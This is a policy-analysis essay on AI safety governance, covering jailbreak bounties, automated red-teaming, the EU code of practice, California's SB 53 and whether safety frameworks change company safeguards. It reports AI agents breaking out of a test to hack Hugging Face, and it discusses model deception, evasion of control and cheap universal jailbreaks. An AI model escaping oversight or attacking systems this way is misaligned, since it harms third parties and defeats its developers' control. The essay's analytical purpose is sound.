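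Anthropic recognised in 2025 that its prizes might be too low. It planned to track the number of active entrants and consider paying more if universal jailbreaks were worth more than the bounty. The maximum prize has since risen. Anthropic also planned to use bounty entrants to test whether its slower monitoring classifiers would catch people who got past the live ones. By February 2026 it had made this monitoring a lower priority because the results were not useful enough, so the bounty now tests less of the system than Anthropic had intended.

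Bounties cannot find some kinds of failure. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers were not running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. Bounty hunters were attacking the classifiers throughout those eleven months, but on a version of Claude that had them switched on, so they could not have discovered the gap.

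### Whether secrecy hides failures

Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they are part of it. Without permission, they may not reveal the questions, how the classifiers work, or any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. The questions could guide someone planning an attack, and a jailbreak that no longer works on Claude might still work on another company's model. Anthropic supports more openness about software flaws, agreeing with the common view that publishing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. A software company can usually fix a specific flaw, but retraining a classifier may leave similar jailbreaks working.

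These reasons do not justify hiding how many people entered, how many won, or how long repairs took, since those figures would be little help to an attacker. Anthropic admitted that its repairs were slow, which shows that a company can disclose failures without endangering anyone. But the company decides what to disclose, and an entrant who thinks the company is ignoring a serious jailbreak cannot warn the public without breaking the agreement.

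### When an automated system beats the entrants

In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build a system that could find jailbreaks better than all its bounty participants combined. It wanted to prepare for state-backed attackers, who might be more capable than anyone a bounty attracts. It had "moderate confidence" that it could build the system by January 2027 and finished it on 6 October 2026.

Anthropic compared the system with the bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 pairings of a question with a classifier and tied it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

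The score overstates the evidence because one good jailbreak could work on all eight questions against the same classifier, and three classifiers are a small sample. Anthropic also ran both sides of the contest and judged the result. Its terms allow it to use all submissions for research, so the system may have learned from the submissions of some of the people it beat. The October update omits the system's computing cost and what access it had to the classifiers, but Anthropic plans to publish a fuller account.

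Despite these doubts, the speed of automated testing is valuable because engineers can test a new classifier in two days, repair it and test it again in less time than a single bounty takes. OpenAI also automates attacks, and those on GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 hours on A100-class chips, according to the security vendor Penligent. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that would cost more than $700,000, or more than 14 times OpenAI's top biological prize.

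The result also weakens bounties as proof of safety. If a machine can find better jailbreaks in two days than people submitted over months, an unclaimed bounty is little evidence that a safeguard would withstand a well-equipped attacker. Such attackers may soon become more common, since outsiders can build automated systems too.

Ordinary software bounties have already had to adapt to automation. In August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* reported that Xbow, an AI agent built by a Seattle company, had become the first autonomous system of its kind to top the leaderboard of HackerOne, the platform that also hosts Anthropic's bounties. Xbow got there by entering bounties, so automation does not have to replace them. People who attack chatbots for prizes can also use AI tools, and may find kinds of weakness that a company's own system was not designed to look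 for.

A bounty also gives someone who stumbles on a jailbreak a reason to report it instead of selling it, which no internal system can do. But it is a weak outside check as long as the company picks the questions, judges the entries and controls what entrants may say. An independent body could judge the entries and publish the number of entrants, hours spent, winners and days taken to make repairs. Anthropic and OpenAI have already released some figures of this kind. Anthropic published the hours and the winners' names for its February 2025 challenge, and OpenAI's software bounty had rewarded 409 reports by March 2026, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty to Catch AI Abuse*.

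## Whether the EU code and SB 53 require stronger safeguards or only disclosure

A company can end a bounty programme or turn away government testers whenever it likes, but it cannot opt out of the European Union's AI Act or California's SB 53. Both laws leave each company to write its own safety framework and decide how much risk it will accept. Neither sets a minimum strength for safeguards, such as a number of hours of expert attack that a biological classifier must withstand. The EU code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act, goes further than SB 53 because it restricts what a signatory may do when a model fails the company's own test.

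### How the EU code works

The code's rules on systemic risk are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025. Every signatory must assess four risks:

- CBRN weapons. The model could make such weapons much easier to build or use, or make an attack much worse.
- Loss of control. People could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence. The model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
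- Harmful manipulation. Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include threats to public mental health, privacy and non-discrimination, child sexual abuse material, and non-consensual intimate images. The company itself judges whether a risk meets the three requirements for counting as systemic: it must be specific to the abilities of the most capable models, have a significant effect on the European market, and be able to spread at scale.

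For each risk it identifies, the company describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity, the two parts of expected harm. Under the chapter, signatories should also consider both when they are unsure how to interpret its list of risks. But an estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", which two companies could use for risks that differ a hundredfold. The code therefore only partly addresses Collman and colleagues' complaint that companies never say how much risk remains.

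The company then compares the model with risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous ability that the company must define in its framework. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can do. In biology, for example, a company might set one tier at helping a novice through a known laboratory procedure and a higher one at helping an expert team design a new pathogen. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests understate the model's abilities or its safeguards fail.

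If the risk is unacceptable by these criteria, the company may not proceed. It must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, strengthen its safeguards, and assess the risk again. The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the chapter gives jailbreaking as an example. The chapter therefore requires actual protection, but it sets no numerical standard for it.

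Signatories report all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the most capable models. By the time a model goes on sale, the AI Office should normally have an unredacted Model Report that justifies the release and gives the relevant test results. The report must compare the model's risk when its safeguards are in place to its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities. This comparison is close to an estimate of the harm the safeguards avert, although the company makes it itself. A company must usually update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

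The EU code also requires company boards to oversee whether the people managing systemic risk have enough staff, money and computing power, though it sets no minimum for any of them. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed. A company normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, whereas the rules of the biological bounties can require entrants to stay silent indefinitely.

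CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond what companies were doing in July 2025. It noted that companies still choose their own acceptable level of risk, but thought that setting tiers in advance would stop them from adjusting that level just before a release. The protection is weaker than CSET suggests, because a signatory may revise its framework if it records how and why and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The new version must still be at least "state-of-the-art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. The AI Office would also see the change, which outsiders could not count on when frameworks were purely voluntary.

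### Why discrimination is not one of the four risks

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside weapons and cyberattacks. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of further risks for companies to consider. The final text gives it as an example of a risk that companies must consider, but a company can conclude that the risk from its model is not systemic.

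The legal argument for this choice rests on how the AI Act defines systemic risk. The independent experts who chaired the drafting said the definition centers on risks linked to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An employer can discriminate with an old or simple model, so rules for a few frontier developers would miss much of the problem. Capability tiers also suit weapons risks better than discrimination. Testers can check whether a model solves virology problems, but the fairness of a hiring system depends heavily on how the employer uses it.

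However, the Act's definition also protects fundamental rights. A small bias in a model that thousands of employers use could affect more people than a severe bias in one firm's software. The chapter reflects part of this argument by listing discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk and treating a model's reach as something that can worsen a risk. Harmful manipulation is on the main list, even though fraudsters and propagandists don't need the newest model either. The legal definition therefore explains only part of the difference in treatment.

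Under the EU code, a company must set measurable risk tiers for manipulation but may use other criteria for discrimination, even if it finds discrimination to be a systemic risk. The company must tell the AI Office how it reached its list of systemic risks, which lets officials object, but a rejected job applicant has no such opportunity.

The rules on serious incidents cover present harms better. A signatory must report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It has ten days if the model's involvement led to a death, and 15 days if it led to serious harm to someone's mental or physical health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A single suicide could therefore require a report, although suicide is not one of the four risks. The signatory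 would also have to investigate the cause and report its response.

### Signatories and the Commission's powers

Companies can reduce paperwork and legal uncertainty by signing the code, because the Commission presumes that a company following it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. CSET reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic had voiced support for the code, while Meta had announced that it would not sign. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

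The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so Anthropic, for example, has two extra years for Claude Opus 4.

The Commission needs people who can use its considerable powers. The chairs called for 100 staff in its AI safety unit, higher pay and faster hiring, citing the UK AI Security Institute as a model. The UK institute has attracted experts from leading companies even though, unlike the AI Office, it cannot order companies to do anything. The chairs feared that the AI Office would lose these experts to Britain. They also reported that its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned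 to follow developments in frontier AI.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the Commission is using these powers well. They would hear about a recall, but companies submit their reports confidentially, and a company might fix a weak classifier after an official asks about it without announcing the change. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, which CSET criticised as a serious limit on public scrutiny.

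### Which models and harms SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described SB 53 as the first law of its kind in the United States.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), assigns duties based on training compute and revenue. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model has some duties, but most of the demanding ones apply only to a "large frontier developer", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

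A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or assault that would be a crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
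- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes much of the harm that people worry about. If a chatbot contributed to a thousand suicides, each death would count as a separate incident, which is why California needed SB 243 as well. The wording on cyberattacks also appears to exclude attacks that a human closely directs, such as a criminal using a model to attack a hospital. Such attacks are a large part of the cyber misuse that companies already report.

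SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths is much lower than the companies' own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people, and Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats. SB 53 makes companies plan for smaller disasters than their voluntary policies emphasise, but it doesn't require them to put the largest expected harm first. A chemical attack that might kill 60 people and a pandemic that might kill 20 million are both catastrophic risks under the law, and a company may divide its effort between them as it chooses.

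The statute also excludes risks from information that people could find in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore cannot use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This baseline is closer to Google DeepMind's, which assumes no generative AI, than to one that changes with each new model release.

The compute test may already exclude some very capable models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). That figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts, according to a clarification relayed by a pseudonymous LessWrong user in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter noted that Anthropic's largest models may still have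 used more.

If Anthropic has trained even one model above the compute threshold, it remains a frontier developer. But the duties to publish risk assessments at release and to report incidents apply only to models above that threshold. A more efficient training method could therefore exempt a model from these duties without making it less dangerous.

The EU threshold, 10²⁵ operations, is a tenth of California's. The chairs of the code worried about setting it that low because they expected hundreds of models to cross it within a few years, including many well behind the frontier. The Commission can change the EU threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but the legislature would have to make the change.

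### What companies must do under SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, secure their models and manage the risks of using them internally. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The law doesn't specify any safeguard or required result. A company could comply by publishing a framework with a high threshold and a weak filter, then using that filter when a model crossed the threshold.

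Once the company has published its framework, however, it must follow it. It can change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

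Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public will see only an annual summary without company names, starting in 2027.

Employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. These protections could matter a great deal for biological safeguards, since an employee may know that a classifier is weak long before any outsider does. But late amendments, listed in an analysis for the California Legislature, excluded contractors. Contractors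 were the people using Claude during the eleven months when its biological classifiers were off on their platforms.

The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The AI Act's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would cost the same company $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. A fine under SB 53 could still embarrass a company or help someone suing it, but the money alone would not justify delaying an important launch.

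Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and the office must first learn of the violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. If so, enforcement could favour harms that reporters can see, and whistleblowers would have to report the others.

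### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a violation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group said that the framework required safeguards against the model itself behaving deceptively or sabotaging safety work once it reached High, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

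OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model with High cyber ability could also work independently over long periods, and that this model could not. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure whether a model could work independently over long periods and had relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgment.

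The dispute shows a weakness in using a company's own document as the legal standard. The company writes the promise, interprets it, and runs the tests that determine whether it applies. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking the framework. A court could therefore rule against OpenAI even if the company sincerely believed its reading was correct. This risk gives companies a reason to promise less or write more vaguely.

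Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The complaint did show that, since the start of 2026, outsiders can accuse a company of breaking the law, rather than only of hypocrisy, when it appears to break a safety promise.

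### The Hugging Face hack

OpenAI's agents caused a much more serious incident in July 2026 when they broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that month that SB 53 did not cover the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the same.

SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them narrowly. Loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has come about, which for property damage means more than $1 billion. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it does so in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company can therefore lose control of hundreds of agents for days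 without having to report it.

The EU code sets a lower bar for reporting. It requires a report within five days if a model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach, and it applies during development as well as after release. It also directs companies to consider near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses are some of the only evidence available about rare catastrophes before one happens.

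Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, the original bill. Eight members of Congress opposed that bill in 2024 and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Within two years, one kind of failure that the bill's supporters feared had happened.

California pursued OpenAI anyway. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public, according to the department's *It’s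 the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that the state also accused the company of stonewalling its investigations.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks. It says OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and not limited to AI. The state is asking for an injunction as well as penalties, so a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

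OpenAI can contest these allegations in court, but the case suggests that broad, old laws may put more pressure on a company than a narrow new one. The case followed a failure that made headlines around the world, and the state has not shown that it would act as forcefully against a weak biological safeguard that no one had yet exploited.

### What each law adds

| Subject | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
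| Models covered | More than 10²⁵ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The company | The company |
| When a model exceeds the company's own limit | The company may not proceed until it has reduced the risk | The company must do whatever its framework says |
| Outside testing | Usually required | The company must disclose how much it used |
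| What the government receives | The full framework and Model Report | Summaries of internal risks, and incident reports |
| What the public receives | Summaries, where necessary | The framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| Whistleblowers | The code discourages retaliation; its chairs wanted stronger legal protection | Legal protection for employees who manage these risks |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

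The European system has more control over safeguards because officials can examine a company's reasoning and stop a sale. California gives outsiders more information. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with the company's public framework, but in Europe it might have had only a summary. The two laws partly fill each other's gaps, since a company that operates in both places has to explain itself to European officials and to the Californian public. CSET also expected companies to rarely train a separate model for Europe because of the cost, so European safeguards could protect people elsewhere.

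### Separate documents for legal duties

Anthropic and OpenAI handle their legal obligations separately from their best-known safety policies. In the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it handles requirements such as SB 53's in "separate compliance frameworks" to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important.

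OpenAI published its equivalent, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026. It explains how the company meets SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework included internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

There are good reasons for this separation, since a policy that tried to satisfy every law could turn into a long checklist, and staff might lose sight of its main goals. But it affects what the state can enforce. SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes under the statute, so promises made only in a separate voluntary policy may not be binding. In its complaint, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, but OpenAI could now argue that only the governance document is. The ban on misleading statements still covers anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so a company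 can't safely advertise safeguards it doesn't use.

OpenAI's document also contains some of the best evidence that a law can change which risks a company considers. It covers harmful manipulation and all CBRN risks, as the EU code requires, although in 2025 OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, nuclear weapons and radiological weapons under its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold in September 2025, two months after the Commission published the final code. The code may have influenced that decision too.

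These changes bring neglected categories back into companies' written assessments, but a company that assesses manipulation might still conclude that the risk is low and build no new safeguards. The AI Office could press for more. Evidence of a real shift would be staff assigned to the problem, or test results showing that the model had become harder to misuse for manipulation.

### Laggards and leaders

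Both laws could help by making careless companies improve or by making careful ones keep the protections they have. SB 53 puts only weak pressure on careless companies to improve. Six companies that promised frameworks at the Seoul summit had still not published one in late 2025, and California can now fine any of them that meets the law's size tests. But SB 53 does not require a new framework to contain good safeguards. Six months after the law took effect, FAR.AI estimated that an attacker could find a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 for $58. That result would violate SB 53 only if xAI had promised something better.

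SB 53 also misses developers that train efficiently or earn too little revenue. A company below the compute threshold has no duties under the statute, even if it releases a dangerous open-weight model. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that California might then need another law.

The EU code could do more than SB 53 to improve the weakest safeguards because it requires frameworks to be "state of the art". The AI Office could ask a company whose safeguards FAR.AI broke easily why it had not adopted defences its rivals already use. Companies could still dispute how much the code demands, since it requires "appropriate" safeguards and defines that term to include both best practices and more advanced methods. CSET listed xAI's Grok 3 among the models above the European threshold, so xAI has duties under the EU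 AI Act. Repeating FAR.AI's ranking in 2027 would give a first indication of whether those duties are having any effect.

The code also requires safeguards to withstand fine-tuning attacks, which is harder for open-weight models because people often fine-tune downloaded models to remove refusals. A developer whose model reached an unacceptable tier for biological weapons would therefore struggle to justify releasing the weights. This could stop European companies from releasing such models, but if a foreign developer ignored the Act and released one, the Commission could not recall the copies left online.

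SB 53 can stop a company from quietly ignoring a promise it has put in its legal framework, but not from openly withdrawing one. Almost two months after the law took effect, Anthropic rewrote its policy and withdrew its broad promise to pause. The law allows this as long as the company publishes and explains the change, and Anthropic did both in detail. This was a disappointing early test of whether SB 53 can slow down leading AI companies.

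The EU code makes it harder for signatories to drop some safeguards. A signatory that stopped using its biological classifiers would have to convince the AI Office that the risk was still acceptable, and showing that a competitor had no classifiers would not be enough. The code does make one exception based on what others have released. Its requirement to protect model weights does not apply to a model less capable than one that people can already download. This exception makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, so protecting it would avert little harm.

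### Faster reports and independent audits

New York and Illinois have each gone further than California in one respect. In October 2025, while New York's RAISE Act awaited the governor's signature, MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, described it as similar to SB 53 and thought the two might become more closely aligned. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Faster reporting would help officials respond sooner, but it does not strengthen a company's safeguards.

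Illinois's SB 315 could do more. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with enough access could have examined OpenAI's evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, instead of leaving outsiders to argue over the wording, and might also have noticed that Anthropic's classifiers were not running on its contractors' platforms. Under the White House accord, six companies have voluntarily agreed to hire auditors a year before the law requires it.

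The value of an audit will depend on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is the company's own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass every year. An auditor could also report how many hours it took to break the safeguards in each category and compare the result with other companies'. That would give regulators a basis for setting a minimum standard, which neither California nor the EU code has done.

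## Whether companies would have built the same safeguards anyway

An auditor can measure how hard a safeguard is to break, but not whether the company would have built it without a rule. If a company has 40 engineers working on biological safeguards and would have had 30 without its safety framework, the framework accounts for ten of them. If the company would have reached 40 anyway but a year later, the framework brought some protection forward, which also averts harm. Nobody can observe the same company without its framework, so outsiders have to compare companies, examine the timing of events, and ask why some kinds of harm get more protection than others.

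### Other reasons to guard against catastrophe

A company whose chatbot helped someone start an epidemic might not survive the public reaction, with or without a framework. Fear of blame alone could persuade its directors to pay for a biological classifier. Reporters also write about bioweapons, even though they have no AI-assisted attack to cover, so a strong biological safeguard doesn't prove that a company has stopped letting news coverage set its priorities. But publicity should mainly produce protection that reporters can see working, such as refusals of obviously dangerous questions. It gives a company less reason to build safeguards that withstand 50 hours of attacks by an expert, or to search old conversations for jailbreaks it missed. Anthropic has worked on both, so fear of headlines doesn't fully explain its safeguards.

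Liability gives companies only a weak motive to build safeguards when the harm is very large. If an epidemic did $5 trillion of damage and the company responsible was worth $500 billion, the company could pay for a tenth of the damage at most. Victims would also struggle to prove that the epidemic wouldn't have happened without a chatbot's answers. A hacked bank can count its losses and may be able to trace the attack, so liability should be a stronger motive for cyber safeguards.

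Customers give companies reasons both to build safeguards and to limit them. Businesses want a supplier that won't embarrass them, but they object when safeguards interrupt their own work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), many users complained that the model's safeguards were too broad. The company also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and said this carried "real costs for us with customers".

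Staff conviction is the explanation whose effect is hardest to separate from that of the frameworks. People who worry about engineered pandemics may join a company, persuade it to publish a strict framework, and then build strong classifiers. The company would then have both, even if the framework had no effect on the classifiers. Karnofsky says Anthropic's policy changed his colleagues' priorities, which is some evidence that the framework itself mattered, but he can't know what they would have done without it.

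### Companies with detailed and thin frameworks

If frameworks matter, companies with better ones should have better protection. METR checked the twelve frameworks published by December 2025 for nine common elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting a release. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies, partly on their frameworks. The table shows METR's findings and the experts' grades alongside FAR.AI's jailbreak estimates from July 2026.

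| Company | Framework elements METR found, out of nine | Framework grade, July 2026 | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | B- | None found; more than $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 9 | C+ | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | C | Under $300 |
| Meta | 9 | C- | Not in FAR.AI's ranking |
| xAI | 6 | D | $58 |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | Not in FAR.AI's ranking |

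Among the four companies that FAR.AI tested, those with better grades had stronger protection. With so few companies, and a tie at the top, that pattern would occur by chance about one time in twelve. METR's count of elements predicts protection less well, since a company can write a paragraph on each element without building a good classifier. Google DeepMind had every element, and FAR.AI still easily broke its safeguards.

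xAI is the most informative case because it has a framework and weak safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. xAI's overall score fell from 1.23 in July 2025 to 0.65 a year later, although the Institute had changed its indicators. Thresholds evidently achieve little at a company without people to act on them. That fits the idea that staff beliefs produce both good frameworks and good safeguards, but it also fits Karnofsky's account, in which a policy helps committed staff get cooperation from everyone else.

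Meta and DeepSeek provide less evidence, because neither has a comparable test result. Meta's framework sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous model could fall below them if other tools offered similar help. DeepSeek's lack of a framework may be a result of its weak safeguards rather than their cause, because a company whose business model is to release open-weight models has less use for a detailed framework.

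The grades have other weaknesses as evidence. The Institute stopped collecting material on 3 June, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba had not answered the Institute's survey, so the graders knew less about them. It also reported that several graders were prominent voices on the dangers of advanced AI. Mistral complained that the method penalised open models. The main weakness is that the framework grades are judgments of companies' policies, and no part of the index measures biological protection separately.

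### Adoption, crossing or a rival's example

Anthropic adopted its policy in September 2023, published its classifier research 16 months later, and first put the classifiers on a released model in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguard came long after the policy was adopted. Anthropic acted because its models were nearing the threshold, or because the danger that the threshold was meant to track was growing. A worried company with no policy might have reacted to that danger at about the same time.

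OpenAI released its first model with High-level biological safeguards two months after Anthropic's May launch. British government testers had begun attacking OpenAI's prototypes in May, so OpenAI must have started work earlier, rather than in response to the launch. It might have taken ideas from Anthropic's January paper, but it also had its own evidence of risk. METR records that OpenAI had found that unprotected versions of models such as deep research, its tool for long research tasks, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

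The order of events was similar for hacking. OpenAI began testing its models' cyber abilities in 2023 but added cyber-specific safeguards only in 2025, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that its models' scores on a set of hacking puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, and that OpenAI had started planning as though every new model could reach its High threshold. This is decent evidence that thresholds led to safeguards, because the company was preparing for a model to cross one before any had.

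In February 2026, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its policy, presumably without replacing the staff who cared about them. This change could provide a better test. If its nuclear classifier stays as hard to break as before, Anthropic is probably maintaining it out of conviction or fear of blame. If the classifier falls behind the biological one, the policy was probably part of the reason Anthropic maintained it. Anthropic would have to publish test results for both classifiers to make this comparison possible.

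### When blocking is cheap

Anthropic's latest published classifiers for CBRN weapons refuse so few ordinary requests that a company could use them without losing much revenue, even if no framework required them. Cyber safeguards disrupt the work of many more paying customers. Companies that considered only revenue would therefore have strong safeguards against biological weapons but weak ones against cyberattacks.

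In 2026 Anthropic withheld its best hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In an outside test it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. On 7 April Anthropic gave access through *Project Glasswing* (2026) to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

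Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of this. According to a footnote in the company's *System Card* (2026), the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The card's conclusions under the policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic could therefore have sold Mythos to everyone in April without breaking the policy, which is its best-known safety promise. One post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the company did miss a publication deadline in the policy.

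The policy may still have helped indirectly. Anthropic monitored its partners with probes like those it had developed for its biological classifiers. The probes detected three kinds of request: ones that are almost always malicious, such as writing a computer worm; riskier work with some legitimate uses, such as developing an attack from a known flaw; and common work, such as searching for flaws. The probes blocked nothing, because the partners needed the model's full abilities. When Anthropic later wanted to block hacking requests from the public, it already had a method that needed little compute and engineers who knew how to use it.

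### From Mythos to Fable 5

On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners. It also acknowledged that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. One week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

A company can accept a high rate of false refusals for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with strong safeguards that were less precise than it had wanted. The classifiers blocked many harmless security requests and sent them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. They also flagged almost every question about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. The false refusals annoyed biologists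 and security workers, but accepting them let Anthropic start selling the model to everyone else sooner.

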